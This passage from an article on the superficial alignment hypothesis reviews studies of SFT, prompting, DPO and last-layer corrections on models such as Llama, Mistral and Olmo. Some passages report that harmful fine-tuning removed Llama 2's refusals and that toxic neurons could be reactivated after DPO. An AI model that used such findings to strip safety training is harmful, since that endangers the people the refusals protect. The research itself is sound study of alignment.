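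They also found that much of URIAL's success didn't depend on the examples. Lin and colleagues had made the base model always choose its most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed, so one effect of post-training is to make the quality of answers less dependent on sampling settings.

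Where examples did help, style accounted for much of the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on first answers without examples, 6.83 with the three example answers alone, and 6.95 with the answers and their questions. But when Zhao and colleagues paired each question with the answer to a different one, the score fell to 5.69, so the content of the examples mattered too.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with SFT on the same examples, with as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000. When the examples were high-quality, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but SFT was clearly better on follow-up questions. A prompt can therefore replace a small amount of SFT for single questions. Prompting couldn't match the official tuned models, whose developers had used far more data and often preference tuning too.

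### Reasoning after the style has settled

Ratings of chatbot answers are a poor test of whether tuning improves ability, because good style alone can get a high rating. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tasks with checkable answers. They used SFT to train Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions.

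GPT-4o sorted Llama 3's wrong answers to mathematics and multi-step questions by type of mistake. The training examples split each problem into smaller questions and put the final answer after a marker. The model had largely learned this format after 100 examples, and more data improved its formatting little. Its reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set of up to 7,500.

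Accuracy followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where

- P is the model's accuracy on the task;
- D is the number of training examples;
- b is a constant fitted to each model and task.

If 1/b were 0.1, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. The law can't hold for ever, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but it held over the range tested. This contradicts the idea that a few examples are enough to bring out everything a model can do.

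Another of their experiments shows how a comparison of chatbots can miss this. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task, then had GPT-4o choose the better answer:

| Task | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
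| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On arithmetic, the judge nearly always preferred the chattier model, even though that model was right less than a third as often as the other. The same preference could explain some of LIMA's wins with human judges, though most of its test prompts had no single correct answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues accept that the model may have reasoned more accurately because it learned to apply an ability it already had, and one of their results shows how large this effect can be. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff, and the base model got 8 per cent of the direct questions right. After SFT on multi-step questions that contained no newer information, it got 32 per cent right. The training could not have supplied the answers, so the model was probably making better guesses or better use of what it knew.

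All of these experiments used SFT. They are strong evidence against the broad claim that tuning teaches only style, but they don't test whether preference tuning adds anything more.

### How much a change of wording can recover

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of tuning comes from style. A language model's last layer turns the output of the earlier layers into a score for each possible next token. They froze the earlier layers of a base model and trained a correction to the last layer to match the tuned model's predictions as closely as possible. The base model therefore processed text exactly as before and could differ only in which token it chose. They call whatever this correction recovers "superficial knowledge".

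They tried this on four pairs of base and tuned models. The table shows how much of the tuned model's improvement the correction recovered, calculated from their scores:

| Model | School arithmetic | TruthfulQA | Refusing harmful requests | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% | 100% |
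| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Refusals and clean language seem to need no change to the way the model processes text, but arithmetic needs some. The correction raised Llama 2 7B's arithmetic accuracy from 3.7 to 14.0 per cent, but the tuned version scored 23.0 per cent. The TruthfulQA and harmful-request figures are less precise because each test had only 100 questions.

Changes in style and gains in ability were hard to separate. On the bakery problem, the base model added the three prices per dozen and gave $203. The correction made it begin with "To find the total cost", and this new opening led it to work out each item correctly, though it got the final sum wrong. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain, because Chen and colleagues graded the last number in each reply, and the base model sometimes followed its answer with hints that contained other numbers.

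The part of tuning's effect that the correction fails to recover could come from a small change in an earlier layer that helps the model use what it learned in pretraining, so it isn't necessarily new ability either.

Two further tests confirm that refusals are easy to add and remove. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on data known to break its safety training, and the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 0 to 96 per cent. A similar correction, learned from the model before this fine-tuning, cut the share to 8 per cent and lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by only one point. A correction learned from the 7B model also stopped the 13B base model from answering harmful requests, and raised its arithmetic score from 6.6 to 16.8 per cent. The correction probably transferred a way of answering, since it can't have transferred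 facts stored in the smaller model's weights.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of the disagreement is about words such as "knowledge" and "ability", which Zhou and colleagues did not define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits:

C( T, δ | θ ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

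where

- T is a task, such as solving school arithmetic problems;
- δ is the score to reach;
- θ is the set of weights of a language model, which the program can use at no cost;
- P is a program that performs the task with the model's help.

C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. Without a language model, a program that solves most school arithmetic word problems would presumably be very long. This version of the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes short programs possible for many such tasks.

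Nobody can calculate C exactly, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead built programs of three kinds and recorded the best score at each length. Some put examples in the model's prompt, some included a small training set and fine-tuned the model on it, and some included a set of added weights. They measured length by counting the script and its data, but not standard software libraries. They also used the model to compress the text. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, so examples take fewer bits if they resemble text the model would generate.

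Some very short programs raised base models' scores substantially. On GSM8K, three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. On English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4. This is strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of the information these tasks need.

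It also answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. A few examples may be enough for a model to reach a good score, even if its best score takes thousands. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. No program got an untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, whereas the best program for the pretrained model, at about 625 kilobytes, reached 67.6 per cent. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little extra benefit to either model. They interpret this as post-training making it easy to achieve what pretraining had already made possible.

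That interpretation leaves out the paper's own finding that post-training also raised the best score. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. None of the programs tested for the pretrained model came close to the higher scores, including those that replaced all of its weights. A better program may exist, but the 24-point gap on arithmetic fits new ability at least as well as it fits old ability made easier to use.

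The gap has other possible explanations too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training included training data for these two tests. They also seem to count only the first stage of base-model training as pretraining, so some of the gap could come from the later stages, when Olmo 3's developers added instruction data and reasoning traces.

A more basic limit of the definition is that a short program isn't necessarily a change of style. An instruction to check every calculation takes a few bytes and could make a model more accurate without altering its tone. The length also excludes the work of finding the program, so a prompt that took a year to discover counts the same as an obvious one of equal length. The results therefore support Zhou and colleagues' claim about where a model's information comes from much better than their claim that later training selects a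 format. The results also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the post-trained Olmo 3 had been through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

### What DPO changes inside a model

The experiments that isolate preference tuning most cleanly are on toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a small base model, with no SFT beforehand. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was the model's own, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation produced by steering the same model. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

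To find out how, Lee and colleagues looked at the model's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's internal representation of the text, which makes some next words more likely and others less. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, and picked out the 128 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's "toxic" direction. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.

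DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Small shifts elsewhere in the network moved its internal state away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons, so the neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues say DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. They could make the model toxic again by reactivating those neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5 to 24 per cent as much as DPO did, far less than would be expected if quieting these neurons were the main mechanism.

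The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons moved the model away from the toxic direction and the others moved it closer, so the benefit was the difference between two large, opposing effects. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, they got 85 to 121 per cent of DPO's effect. Results above 100 per cent are unsurprising, since they had left out the changes that increased toxicity.

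Their correction concerns where the change happens more than whether the ability survives. In their models, too, DPO barely altered the neurons' vectors. They could also match or beat DPO by adjusting neuron activity directly, without any training, though some settings made the text less accurate. The result fits Dierking and colleagues' finding that a little training restored opinions their models had seemed unable to express.

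However, toxicity is an easy case for the hypothesis. The preferred answers were text that the model already wrote, so it only had to learn what to avoid. The small change in the weights is also weak evidence that DPO's effects are shallow in general, because small changes across a whole network can change behaviour a lot, as they did here.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* includes a test of something closer to ability. The prompt lists several names, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks for the task assigned to one of them. The base version of OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 times. After SFT it failed 58 times, after DPO 49 times and after RLVR 48 times. Nearly all the improvement came with SFT, and the further gain at DPO is small enough to be chance.

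### Where accuracy gained at the DPO stage comes from

DPO raised accuracy on school arithmetic by much more than that in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. A model that improves this way might have gained a new ability, made better use of an old one, or copied a skill from the stronger models that wrote many of the preferred answers.

A score based on one attempt per problem can't show whether tuning taught the model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose the SFT checkpoint solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time and the DPO checkpoint solves it 60 per cent of the time. On a single attempt, the model will usually appear to have learned to solve the problem. But if a researcher samples 100 answers from the SFT checkpoint, the chance that at least one is right is over 99 per cent, so DPO has made an existing solution more likely. Problems that the SFT checkpoint never solves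 in thousands of attempts, but the DPO checkpoint solves regularly, would be much better evidence of new ability.

A good part of the gain on easy problems probably comes from the model making better use of abilities it already had. The Olmo 3 base model did far better on school arithmetic when Karouzos and colleagues took its most common answer over repeated attempts, so it could already solve many problems that it often got wrong. In Bai and colleagues' programming tests, a suitable prompt improved the model's results slightly more than RLHF did. Neither result measures what DPO added to an SFT checkpoint, though, and the explanation could be different for harder problems.

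Copying is harder to rule out. DPO doesn't imitate the preferred answers as directly as SFT would, but if those answers consistently include working or checks, the model can learn to include them too. If this brings out arithmetic the model could already do, it is only making better use of an old ability. But if the model learns a method it could not use before, DPO has taught it more than style, even though another model had the skill first.

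A researcher could test how much depends on the stronger models by training two copies of the same SFT checkpoint with DPO on the same prompts. One copy would train on pairs of the stronger models' answers and the other on pairs of its own, with the same judge choosing the better answer in each pair. A gain in both copies could not be due to copying the stronger models' answers, though the judge's choices could still have taught the model something. If only the first copy improved, the skill or the format probably came from the stronger models.
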